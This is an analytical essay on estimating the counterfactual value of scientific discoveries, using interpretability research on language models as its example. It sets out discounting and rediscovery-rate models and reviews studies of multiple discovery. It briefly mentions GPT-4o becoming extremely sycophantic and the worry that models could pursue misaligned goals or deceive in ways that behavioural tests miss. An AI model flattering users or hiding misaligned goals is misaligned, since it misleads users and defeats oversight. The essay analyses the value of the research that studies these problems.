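# Estimating the Counterfactual Value of Interpretability's Discoveries

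## What a discovery adds when someone else might have made it

The counterfactual value of a discovery is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. This can be much smaller than the importance of the thing discovered. Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered oxygen in 1772, and Joseph Priestley discovered it independently in 1774. Oxygen matters a great deal to chemistry, but the essay *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* argues that Scheele's finding it added rather little, because Priestley would have found it anyway. Other discoverers had no one so close behind them. Estimating counterfactual value therefore means estimating how much later someone else would have made the discovery and what would have been lost in the meantime.

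Interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains AI models by examining or altering their internal computations. Training, not an engineer, sets the billions of numbers in a language model, so its developers can watch every calculation it performs without knowing what the calculations mean. Behavioral methods study models only through their inputs and outputs, including any reasoning a model writes out. Researchers often call interpretability's tools white-box and behavioral tools black-box.

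### One ability, studied from outside and from inside

Language models process text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A behavioral researcher can give a model a random string of tokens, start the string again, and see whether the model continues it correctly. Repeating the test during training shows that the model learns to do this rather suddenly.

An interpretability researcher with the same model would look at its attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Some of these, called induction heads, find an earlier appearance of the current token and copy whatever followed it. The researcher can switch off such a head and check whether the copying gets worse.

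Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) argues that looking inside the models added very little. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had offered induction heads as an example of how the field helps people foresee what models will do. Segerie replies that ordinary behavioral measurements revealed the sudden gain, and that interpretability showed only that it coincided with the appearance of the heads. He makes the same objection about grokking, in which a model abruptly starts to generalize long after it has memorized its training data, because researchers observed it before they looked inside the model.

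Christopher Potts, who works on interpretability, accepts much of this where safety is concerned. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) discusses the time OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem in the model's behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals revealed the problem or guided the fix. But Potts gives induction heads more credit than Segerie does, because their discovery led to better state space models, a family of designs that compete with the usual architecture for language models. Designers could not have worked out what to build from a copying score alone.

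Proponents also argue that a model's behavior can't show how it reached its answers. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) warns that fluent and useful answers could come from sound reasoning, accidental correlations or the pursuit of misaligned goals. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, treats understanding how models work as overridingly important in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Meanwhile, behavioral methods have improved, and Nanda says in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) that their progress surprised him.

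A recent experiment shows how hard it is to compare interpretability with behavioral methods. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) edited prompts to see which details changed a model's behavior, then asked AI agents to predict the results. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity predicted no better than agents that read only the transcript. The team calls this test a proxy in *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, since anyone with access to the model could have found the answers by running it. The experiment therefore tested the tools on questions that behavioral methods can already answer.

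This disagreement is partly about facts about models and partly about which counterfactual each side uses. Segerie compares interpretability's findings with what the same effort would have produced by other means. A proponent may instead compare them with what we would know if nobody had looked inside the models, so both can be right.

### Three comparison worlds

A comparison world is the world as we imagine it without the paper, researcher or field whose value we are estimating. It includes what the people involved would have worked on instead and what the money would have funded.

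The smallest counterfactual change is to remove one paper. The researcher drops the idea, everyone else carries on, and somebody may or may not pick it up. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* uses this thought experiment to infer the chance of later rediscovery from the frequency of simultaneous discovery. In this scenario, the original researcher is still around and may come back to the idea.

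Imagining history without a researcher is harder than imagining it without a single paper, because the researcher's students, later papers and influence on colleagues disappear too. An essayist in Nautilus asks whether, and how soon, someone else would have proposed a Sun-centered universe without Copernicus, who published shortly before he died in 1543. Other astronomers of the century had the mathematics and the observational skill, but they were committed to an Earth-centered universe. The essayist guesses that the idea would otherwise have waited until the early 17th century, a delay of around sixty years, though this estimate rests on one writer's reading of a handful of rivals.

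Another comparison is with a world without the field, where nobody examines the internals of AI models. This removes both the person who made a finding and any other interpretability researchers who might have made it, so only researchers using other methods could still reach the conclusion. The field may therefore have added a great deal even when none of the individual papers added much, as when five interpretability groups were racing toward the same result.

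The answer also depends on where interpretability's people and money would go if the field didn't exist. If they vanish, behavioral research continues at its old pace. If they move into behavioral research, they may reach the same conclusion sooner than the smaller behavioral field would have. They may also make other valuable discoveries, which we then have to weigh against interpretability's. A funder choosing between the two approaches needs to assume that the money moves, though a historian asking how much of present knowledge came through interpretability might reasonably assume that it vanishes.

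### Value as earlier arrival

In most of these worlds, the discovery is still made, but later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a discovery makes information arrive sooner, so its value is that of "having the information available earlier than it otherwise would have been". He was writing about winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics. Solving a problem that had defeated everyone shows great skill, but if someone else would soon have solved it, the world probably gained little. Bostrom adds that we should compare the gain from earlier arrival with what so able a mathematician could have done by working on something else. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the passage at length in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014).

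Häggström finds the view wise but notices an oddity in it. Svante Linusson and Johan Wästlund announced a proof of Parisi's conjecture on the same day as another group, Chandra Nair, Balaji Prabhakar and Mayank Sharma. If the two proofs were independent, a second proof has no value of its own, and mathematicians would have needed another ten years without either, then each paper is worth nothing. The result would have come out that day without it, even though the two papers together brought the result forward by ten years. Häggström calls these three assumptions almost true, plainly false and pure speculation, respectively.

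The arithmetic is correct, because removing one paper is a different change from removing both. But it means we can't add up the values of single papers to get the value of a field. Rules for sharing credit are meant to fix this.

### The basic model

A simple model quantifies acceleration, which is how much earlier a discovery arrived than it would have in the comparison world. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) starts from the observations that solved problems usually keep yielding benefits year after year and that work one group leaves undone usually gets done later.

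Suppose, then, that a discovery yields a constant benefit b per year from the moment somebody makes it. People tend to count a future benefit for less than a present one, so let r be the discount rate, the yearly rate at which its weight falls. A benefit t years away keeps the fraction e^(−rt) of its weight. Adding up the whole stream gives the gross value:

∫ b·e^(−rt) dt = b/r, for t from zero to infinity.

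Now take the discovery away. Let h be the rediscovery rate, the chance per year that someone else makes the discovery if nobody has yet. When h stays constant, the chance that the world is still without it after t years is e^(−ht). The original discovery adds something at time t only in that case, so its expected counterfactual value is

∫ b·e^(−rt)·e^(−ht) dt = b/(r + h).

Dividing this by the gross value gives the counterfactual share, r/(r + h).

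At a discount rate of 5%, a discovery that yields a benefit of $1 million a year has a gross value of $20 million. If h, the annual rate of rediscovery, is 2.5%, the average wait for a rediscovery is forty years, and the discovery's counterfactual value is about $13.3 million, or two thirds of the gross value. If h is 10%, the average wait falls to ten years and the counterfactual value to about $6.7 million, or one third. These rates are illustrative, and measured values of h vary widely.

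The same expression appears in the economics of patent races. Whitmeyer's *Distributional Competition* (2026) models firms competing for a single prize and compares them with a social planner. The planner values a firm's discovery only for how much sooner it arrives than the rivals' would have. If the rivals' first success arrives at a constant rate h, Whitmeyer's formula for the planner's gain from an immediate discovery reduces to r/(r + h) of the prize, while the firm that makes the discovery collects all of it. Scientific priority works in much the same way, which is one reason to distrust fame as a measure of counterfactual value.

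The share depends heavily on the discount rate. With h at 10%, lowering r from 5% to 2% cuts the share from a third to a sixth, even though the counterfactual value rises from $6.7 million to $8.3 million. With no discounting, the counterfactual value is b/h, the yearly benefit multiplied by the average wait, while the gross value is infinite and the share is zero. An estimate should therefore give the dollar value as well as the share.

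The comparison worlds enter the model through h. If several groups might make the discovery independently of one another, their rates add. Imagine an interpretability finding that behavioral researchers would reach at a rate of 2.5% a year, other interpretability researchers at 6.5%, and its own author, after dropping it once, at 1%. Suppose also that behavioral research would reach it twice as fast if interpretability's people and money moved there. With r at 5%, one and the same finding gets four different shares:

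| Comparison world | Who could still find it | h | Counterfactual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paper removed | Everyone, including the author | 10% | 33% |
| One researcher removed | Everyone except the author | 9% | 36% |
| Field removed, resources vanish | Behavioral researchers | 2.5% | 67% |
| Field removed, resources move | A larger group of behavioral researchers | 5% | 50% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a skeptic and a proponent could agree on every rate and still report shares that differ by a factor of two.

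### Deadlines, and discoveries nobody else would make

Some findings are useful only if they arrive by a certain date. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of breaking a cipher to read a single message. In AI, an example might be a finding that bears on whether to release a particular model, which is no longer useful once the decision is made. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) describes innovation races of this kind, in which innovations arrive at random times and earn nothing after a deadline.

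If people need the finding D years from now, the original discovery matters only if nobody else would have made it by then. The counterfactual share is the probability of that, e^(−hD). The discount rate drops out because the benefit comes on the same date whoever makes the discovery. With h at 10%, the share is 82% for a deadline two years away and 37% for one ten years away. At 2.5%, the ten-year share is 78%. A discovery that is needed soon can therefore be valuable even when others were fairly close to making it.

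If the deadline is unknown and has a constant chance r per year of arriving, averaging e^(−hD) over all possible dates gives the basic formula, r/(r + h). Anyone who finds discounting an odd way to think about knowledge can instead read a rate of 5% as a deadline that is, on average, twenty years away.

At the other extreme, nobody else would ever have made the discovery. Then h is zero and the counterfactual value equals the full gross value. *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* recommends that researchers who want to make a large difference study discoveries that nobody else was anywhere close to making. One candidate is Richard Montague's use of tools from logic to analyze the meaning of sentences, which transformed the study of meaning in linguistics. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* judges that without Montague, those tools would probably have gone unused there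 for a long time. However, it is rarely possible to tell whether a discovery would otherwise have come much later or never.

An estimator can allow for both. If q is the chance that nobody else would ever make the discovery, the share becomes q + (1 − q)·r/(r + h). With q at 20%, h at 10% and r at 5%, the share is 47%, compared with 33% if someone else would certainly make the discovery eventually.

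### What the model leaves out

Treating h as constant is a simplification. New Things Under the Sun notes that a missed discovery may become easier as knowledge fills in around it, or less likely as researchers move on to other subjects. The rate also differs between ideas, and important ones may attract more rivals. Applying the formula to the average rate of a mixed group underestimates the share. If half of a set of equally valuable findings have an h of 2.5% and the other half 17.5%, the average rate of 10% gives a share of one third, but the correct average of their shares is 44%.

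A larger omission is follow-on work. *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (2025) observes that a radical discovery can open a whole field of further research, which the model leaves out by assuming a constant yearly benefit. This is easy to correct if delaying the discovery would delay all the later work by the same number of years. The gross value then includes the value of the later work, and the share stays at r/(r + h). The correction is harder if the later work could have started from something else. For instance, the designers of state space models might have found the same improvements without hearing of induction heads. Bostrom says that getting a result slightly earlier for the sake of further work has great value only if that work is both important and urgent.

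Duplicated effort may still be worth something. In a comment on *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea*, a reader objects that the second group's work is not wasted, because that group understands the discovery at once and can build on it sooner. On this view, rivals lower a discovery's counterfactual value but also help the world use it.

Earlier discovery can also do harm. Segerie warns that successful interpretability could help developers build more capable models as well as safer ones. In an analysis of research spending, the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy considers the possibility that research today brings forward advanced AI. In that scenario, it sees a stronger case for reducing the technology's long-term risks than for speeding up its development. In the model, a harmful discovery has a negative b, so likely rediscovery reduces the harm attributable to the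 discoverer, just as it reduces the credit for a beneficial discovery.

The last omission matters most for interpretability. In the model, a rediscovery replaces the whole of the original finding, but behavioral research may replace only part of it. The copying test shows that a model has learned to copy, and roughly when, but doesn't identify the components responsible. If f is the fraction of the benefit that the rival finding would supply, the counterfactual share is 1 − f·h/(r + h). With r at 5% and h at 10%, the original finding's share is one third if the substitute is complete and two thirds if it is worth half as much. Halving f raises the share as much as cutting h from 10% to 2.5% did. Anyone estimating the share therefore has to consider what the behavioral researchers would have learned and what they could have done with it, as well as when they would have learned it.

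## Counts of independent discoveries

The oldest evidence on how soon someone else would have made a discovery comes from multiples, which are discoveries that two or more groups made independently. A discovery that only one group made is a singleton. We usually have to imagine what would have happened without a particular discoverer, but multiples show us part of it. For example, Priestley's work on oxygen shows what would have happened without Scheele. If most discoveries have a second independent discoverer, the rediscovery rate is high and few papers change much by appearing when they do.

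### Lists of multiples

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists about 150 multiples, or discoveries made independently by more than one person. Another sociologist, Robert Merton, had collected 264 by 1961. The phenomenon was itself discovered independently more than once. Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) names scientists, inventors, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists who had pointed it out over the previous century and a half without taking it much further.

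Merton thought that singletons, rather than multiples, were the exceptions that needed explaining. "All scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", he wrote in 1961, as quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. On this view, many singletons have only one recorded discoverer because the first publication stopped the rivals. Merton also argued that researchers would hardly worry so much about priority if they didn't expect others to make the same discoveries. The historian John Hedley Brooke considers this one of Merton's more plausible arguments.

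Merton's view still allowed for genius. He believed that others would eventually have made each of a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken many scientists to make them all. One person could then be hard to replace even if each of that person's papers was easy to replace.

But the claim is hard to test. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) quotes Merton himself calling it an "apparently incorrigible hypothesis". If any singleton might be a forestalled multiple, no number of singletons can count against it. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley) makes a similar claim about technology, citing surveys in which independent teams invented almost every significant new technology at nearly the same time. Lemley adds that the few true singletons often came from an accident or an experimental error, which is at least a testable suggestion about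 where to look for them.

We can't calculate the rate of multiple discovery from a list of multiples, because the list has no denominator. Merton's 264 cases would be most of science if there had been 300 discoveries, and a tiny part if there had been 300,000. His list leaves out singletons, so we can't use it to tell which is closer. Compilers are also more likely to hear about famous cases, and famous discoveries may have had an unusual number of people pursuing them.

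Compilers also have to decide what counts as the same discovery. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, critics attacked Ogburn and Thomas for being imprecise about this. Energy conservation is a standard example of multiple discovery, but the historian Thomas Kuhn, whom Whitty quotes, saw only the elements of the theory emerging in a rapid and disorderly way before others soon put them together. Compilers who describe a discovery more broadly will count more people as having made it.

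Merton also pointed out that we usually know who solved a problem, but not how many others worked on it without solving it. A discovery is inevitable only if enough capable people try, and he warned that funders who pay for a single team to avoid "wasteful duplication" could keep it from being inevitable. The rediscovery rate therefore depends partly on how many people a field can support.

Some entries on a list are also weak evidence of the value of being first. In 1979, Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about groups, the structures mathematicians use to study symmetry. Camille Jordan had already published most of it in a book in 1870. Whitty reports Peter Cameron's suggestion that nobody had pursued Jordan's result because it was of little use until mathematicians could draw on a much later classification of groups. Jordan was first by more than a century,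 but nearly all the benefit came from the rediscovery. Merton had this kind of case in mind when he argued that repeated discoveries are redundant but not superfluous, since a finding that several people report is less likely to go unnoticed.

### Attempts at a census

In a census, researchers start with every discovery in a field and then look for duplicates. New Things Under the Sun collects five studies from which one can try to estimate the rate of duplication, and the estimates range from 0.02% to about 3%.

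The earliest count comes from Hagstrom (1974), who in 1966 asked 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had ever "anticipated" their work. Of these, 63% said this had happened at least once, and 1.2% said someone had already anticipated their current project. The second figure is more useful for estimating a rate. If respondents were halfway through their projects on average, and the risk stays constant throughout, the chance of being anticipated during a whole project is about 2.5%. Respondents judged for themselves whether the rival's result was the same as theirs.

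Hill and Stein had better data, from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Researchers submit each finished structure to the Protein Data Bank, which normally keeps it confidential until publication. The archive shows when two teams had independently been working on the same or a closely related protein, even if one published first and took the credit. By this measure, 2.9% of proteins had more than one discoverer between 1999 and 2017. Few other fields keep a record of finished but unpublished work.

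Painter and colleagues (2020) looked for new technical words in articles on evolutionary medicine. A new word there usually means someone has borrowed an idea from another field, so two papers that introduce it in the same year may be independent discoveries of the same idea. Of 3,488 words that first appeared between 2007 and 2011 and then stayed in use, 197 (5.6%) appeared in more than one paper in their first year. That is probably too high, because one author can publish two papers with the same new word. New Things Under the Sun guesses that the true figure is nearer 2% or 3%.

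Michaël Bikard's *Idea Twins* (2020) uses citations to find papers that report the same discovery. If later authors keep citing two papers side by side in the same parentheses, they probably credit both with the same finding. Bikard's algorithm found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. INSEAD Knowledge describes four measures of how alike the paired papers are: how often authors cite them together, how similar their text is, how many months separate them, and whether a journal printed them back to back.

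With 29.3 million papers in PubMed, that is one pair for every 2,700 papers, or less than 0.04%. But most papers may not have been eligible. Each twin needs at least five citations, and the algorithm needs the full text of at least three papers that cite both. Nobody knows how many papers meet these criteria. If one in a hundred does, the rate is nearly 4%, and if one in ten does, it is below 0.4%. Bikard's pairs are useful for studying twins, but they don't show how common twins are.

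The lowest figure comes from patents. Until 2013, American law gave a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office could open an "interference" to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) gathered all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014, a number equal to 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from about the same period. I expect this figure to miss many duplicates, because an inventor who learns of a rival may never apply, and an interference requires two live claims to the same invention.

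### Important discoveries attract more rivals

These rates describe an average paper or patent, but most people want to know the counterfactual value of important ones. Protein research again gives the cleanest evidence on those. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only what scientists could have known before starting work, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. More teams worked on the proteins with higher predicted citations. The most popular group of related proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins with several discoverers also collected more citations over five years, 26 compared with 17 for the rest.

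Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Highly cited scientists in Hagstrom's study were more likely to say that someone had anticipated their work. Cotropia and Schwartz (2018) found that patent examiners more often cite valuable patents as grounds for rejecting later applications, though some later applicants may have been adapting an invention they already knew about.

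Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) avoids the main fault of the old lists by choosing the inventions first and then looking for duplicates. Potter took about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline. For 105, or 55%, he found a plausible description, serious attempt or success by someone else. For 72, or 38%, someone else had succeeded or come close. The stricter figure is the better guide to counterfactual value, because the looser one counts descriptions of devices that nobody could yet have built. Julius Lilienfeld, for example, patented an idea similar to the transistor in 1926, when the materials for a working one almost certainly didn't exist.

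Potter tried to leave out copies, such as Thomas Hancock's vulcanized rubber, which Hancock developed after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's. He admits that he often had to use his judgment to decide whether a discovery was independent. Even so, 38% is more than ten times the rate for proteins, and misjudged cases probably can't explain such a large gap.

New Things Under the Sun suggests that the discoveries most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only later, since few researchers are looking for them. Potter offers weak evidence against this. His list includes inventions like these as well as ones whose importance was clear in advance, and the overall rate of independent discovery is still high. A proper test would require separating the two kinds, which he expects to be very difficult.

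### Poisson models and the discoveries nobody made

A census counts discoveries that somebody made. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton and others have used a statistical model to ask about those that nobody made. Imagine a large number of possible discoveries, with many researchers who each have a small, independent chance of making any one of them. The number of people who make a given discovery then roughly follows a Poisson distribution. If the average number of discoverers is μ, the probability that exactly k people make it is

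P(k) = e^(−μ)·μ^k / k!

The model is attractive because it seems to need only a list of multiples. It implies that the number of discoveries with three discoverers, divided by the number with two, equals μ/3. If a list contains one triplet for every three doublets, μ is 1. At that value, 37% of possible discoveries would have no discoverer and 37% would have one, though neither group appears on the list. The remaining 26% would have two or more discoverers, so multiples would make up 42% of the discoveries that somebody made.

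A Poisson model that matched the 3% found for proteins would need a μ of only about 0.06, which would leave 94% of possible discoveries unmade, or about sixteen for every one made. Both figures depend on extending the curve to zero, where there are no data. Adding any number of possible discoveries that nobody had a chance of making would not change the ratio of triplets to doublets, so models that fit the recorded multiples equally well can imply completely different numbers of missing discoveries.

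Differences between ideas cause a larger error. Suppose that nine in ten possible discoveries are obscure, with a μ of 0.1, and the rest are popular, with a μ of 3. Nearly all the doublets and triplets will come from the popular ones. Fitting a single Poisson distribution to those doublets and triplets would give a μ of about 2.6, which implies that 8% of possible discoveries go unmade, when the true figure is 82%.

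The record seems to mix ideas of very different popularity. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) compared Poisson curves with Merton's 264 cases, Simonton's 1,434, 880 from the Protein Data Bank and 624 of their own. All four sets had a long tail, with more very large multiples than a Poisson distribution would produce. A long tail could arise because some ideas attract far more people than others, or because discoverers influence one another. Either would undermine an estimate of how many discoveries nobody made.

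### Papers that displace the same reference

Li and colleagues nevertheless side with Merton. They conclude that breakthroughs come in multiples and are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. Their evidence comes from the disruption index, which compares three groups of later papers. N_i is the number that cite a paper but none of its references, N_j the number that cite both, and N_k the number that cite only the references:

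D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

A high D means later authors cite the new paper and stop citing the work it built on. Li and colleagues argue that D mainly measures whether a paper has displaced its most-cited reference, because that reference receives about 40% of the citations to a typical paper's references. They selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2, and treated papers that displaced the same reference as multiples of one another. Papers by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing form one such pair, since both reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

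Two papers that displace the same reference may still have discovered different things. Li and colleagues answer that highly disruptive papers share a field with their most-cited reference 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% expected by chance. But chance is a very weak baseline, since most papers cite work in their own field. The fields are also as broad as "Molecular Biology", so two papers in the same field can have little else in common.

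A shared reference also doesn't show that the authors worked independently. Li and colleagues present Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper on DNA as an independent proposal of the double helix, alongside James Watson and Francis Crick's. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results before they finished their model. They might well have taken longer without her, so we can't infer from their paper how soon the discovery would have come in her absence.

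The index can also hide real multiples. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that a single citation between co-discoverers can sharply lower a paper's score. Peter Higgs cited François Englert and Robert Brout, who had independently proposed the same explanation of why particles have mass. Later physicists cited both papers, so the index counted them as still relying on Higgs's references. This lowered his paper's D from 0.28 to −0.27, well below the cutoff that Li and colleagues used.

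Kim and colleagues instead trained a model on the whole citation network to represent how later research uses each paper. They then paired physics papers from the same year whose representations were closest, and manually checked the 80 papers with more than 300 citations. Of these, 34 were independent discoveries whose authors acknowledged the other group, 30 came from authors who had spread one finding over several publications, and 16 were neither. Fewer than half of even these closely matched papers were therefore independent discoveries. Without a similar check on the papers in *Is Science Inevitable?*, it's safer to treat them as evidence that important problems attract several influential answers than as evidence that someone else would have found the same answer.

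### Multiples in machine learning and AI-run research

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, applied a version of this method to 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, a major machine learning conference. The method produced 483,809 candidate pairs, and 162 remained after filtering. Only four of those pairs were about the same topic, and Huang confirmed only one. Huang concludes that simultaneous discoveries are about ten times rarer in AI than in physics, and suggests this is because researchers post preprints so quickly that a rival who would have been a co-discoverer ends up citing the first paper.

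If that is right, the low count is weak evidence of how replaceable AI papers are. Suppose rivals would reach a finding at a rate of 10% a year but give up once they see it in print. The chance of a duplicate is 18% if two years pass between the start of the work and its publication, but 1.7% if only two months pass. Faster publication could therefore produce a tenfold difference with the same number of rivals.

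The count has other gaps. Huang used only citations between ICLR papers, and the confirmation test excluded pairs in which one paper cites the other, as Higgs's paper did. 71% of rejected submissions never reappeared in any index, and some of those may have been duplicates whose authors gave up.

AI systems have begun to produce multiples. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and dates its model's discovery of the core algorithm to October 16, so the model can't have copied OpenAI's published proof. The pair looks like a true multiple. The simpler proofs that researchers posted within days, which Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), came after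 the announcement and aren't evidence of independent discovery. Work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, is harder to classify. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that their solutions can "blow up" under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool couldn't have influenced its model. Buckmaster and Alpöge later proved blowup without an outside force, so the two teams' published theorems also differ. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI's proof doesn't show what would have happened without his work.

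### From a field-wide rate to one interpretability finding

A field-wide rate is a reasonable starting point when we know nothing else about a finding. For an ordinary paper, the censuses suggest a 2% or 3% chance that someone else is about to publish the same thing. For a finding that many people wanted in advance, Potter's 38% may be closer, although it comes from historic inventions, which are very different from research on language models. These figures are shares of discoveries, so converting them to yearly rates requires assuming how long the work takes.

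The circumstances of a finding can raise or lower the estimate. In mathematics, Whitty notices that multiples often follow an "unlocking idea". For example, Yitang Zhang and James Maynard made independent advances on the gaps between prime numbers in 2013, after a breakthrough by three other mathematicians in 2005. By contrast, Whitty thinks a 1998 proof about coloring graphs was very unlikely to be discovered simultaneously, because it depended on difficult machinery that only a small, well-coordinated group used. By analogy, an interpretability finding made by applying a published tool to a freely available model probably had more potential discoverers than one that required access to a company's private model.

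An average doesn't show which kind of finding we have. Suppose that one finding in ten is popular and has a 30% chance of a twin, while the others have a 0.3% chance. The average is about 3%, but no finding has a chance near that. If we discover a twin of a given finding, the probability that it was popular rises from 10% to 92%. If we look and find none, the probability falls only to 7%. A known twin is therefore strong evidence that a finding was replaceable, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it wasn't. This is a good reason to trace interpretability's multiples case by case.

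Counts of multiples also tend to miss behavioral researchers, the rivals who matter most in the dispute over interpretability. Painter and colleagues matched papers by their vocabulary, and Bikard matched them by whether later authors cited them together. Neither method would be likely to pair an interpretability paper with a behavioral study that reached the same practical conclusion, because the two might use different words and appeal to different readers. The resulting rate is therefore much less informative about a world without the field than about a world without one paper. Even if no other interpretability paper reported a finding, behavioral researchers could have been about to reach it by another route.

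## How long rediscovery takes

Multiples show us which rivals were already close behind when a discovery was published. For every other discovery, we need to know how long rediscovery would have taken. Publication usually prevents us from finding out, because the people most able to rediscover the result hear about it and work on something else. Inventors have good reason to search patents before they start on a device, and academics to search the literature, because repeating known work earns them little. Estimates of the time to rediscovery therefore come from extrapolation or from unusual cases in which a discovery stayed hidden.

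### From scooping to rediscovery

Matt Clancy, who writes New Things Under the Sun, extrapolates from the 2–3% chance that a rival publishes an ordinary finding first. Suppose that an idea takes a year to work out and publish, and that this chance applies to that year. Now suppose the researcher drops the idea. Clancy assumes that the chance of someone else publishing it stays at 2–3% in every later year, so each year there is a 97–98% chance that nobody does. Over twenty years, the chances multiply:

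0.97^20 ≈ 0.54 and 0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

There would therefore be a 54–67% chance that nobody else had published the paper two decades later. If the project takes two years instead of one, the yearly chance of 2–3% roughly halves, and the range rises to 74–82%. With a yearly chance of 0.1%, the figure is 98%. But Clancy suggests that an important paper might have a 10% chance each year of being published by someone else, which leaves a 12% chance that nobody does so within twenty years.

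These yearly chances are approximately the rediscovery rate h in the basic model, so the calculation also assumes that h is constant. Some invented numbers show how much that assumption matters. If the rate stays at 2.5% a year, there is a 61% chance that nobody makes the discovery within twenty years. If it starts at 2.5% but grows by 5% a year as researchers fill in the surrounding knowledge, that chance drops to a little over 40%. If it instead shrinks by 5% a year as researchers lose interest in the subject, the chance rises to 73%. In that case, there is also a 61% chance that nobody ever makes the discovery.

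The average rate of rediscovery can also fall over time because people find the easier ideas first, even if no single idea becomes harder to find. Suppose that one idea in ten has a rate of 16% a year and the rest have a rate of 1%, which again averages 2.5%. After twenty years, 74% of all the ideas would still be missing, but only 4% of those with the 16% rate would be. The average rate among the missing ideas would have fallen to just over 1%.

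### Discoveries that stayed hidden

Patent offices keep new applications secret for a while, so inventors can unknowingly repeat each other's work. The United States used to publish applications only when it granted a patent, which could take years. The American Inventors Protection Act made publication eighteen months after filing the default. In *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020) counted how often existing applications blocked later ones and found that the change reduced duplication. New Things Under the Sun puts the reduction at 5–15%. The longer secrecy under the old rule therefore doesn't explain most of the blocked applications. Some applicants may have searched badly, and others may have been adapting an invention they knew about.

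Clancy also estimates an upper limit on how many patented inventions someone reinvents over a later decade. Examiners cited about 14% of a large sample of American patents as grounds for rejecting a later application as not new. Applicants can often get around such a rejection by narrowing their claims. In another sample, examiners rejected 56% of applications for lack of novelty at some point, but only 32% of applications failed in the end. Even if lack of novelty caused every failure, only 57% of the applications rejected for it (32 out of 56) failed. Taking 57% of the 14% gives an upper limit of 8% over the decade, or about 0.8% a year. Clancy hesitates to rely on this figure because it leaves out inventors who gave up after finding the earlier patent and may include people who copied it.

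During the First World War, scientists in the Allied countries lost most contact with those in Germany and the other Central Powers, and an Allied boycott prolonged the split after the war. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, found that the share of citations going to the other camp's recent research fell by about 85%. Citations to the other camp's prewar research did not fall disproportionately, which suggests that scientists probably hadn't heard of the new work and weren't refusing to cite it out of patriotism.

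The two sides' paper titles became less alike, by half a standard deviation relative to titles from the same country. We might expect their research to have stayed similar if each side had been about to make the other's discoveries anyway, so this suggests a low rediscovery rate. The evidence is indirect because titles reveal topics better than results. The separation also made rediscovery harder. After 1914, American biochemists, who had depended on leading research from abroad, published about 30% fewer papers a year relative to American biologists, who had depended on research at home. Removing a single paper would hinder potential rediscoverers much less.

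Soviet and American mathematicians spent far longer apart. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, describe how the Soviet government restricted travel, foreign publication and letters to varying degrees between 1922 and 1992. By the late 1980s, the two countries specialized in very different areas. Americans published about three times as many mathematics papers overall, but Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, and only 0.06 in statistics. Borjas and Doran attribute much of the difference to where a few influential people happened to work. John Milnor and Raoul Bott, for example, inspired a body of American research on the topology of manifolds that Soviet mathematicians never replicated.

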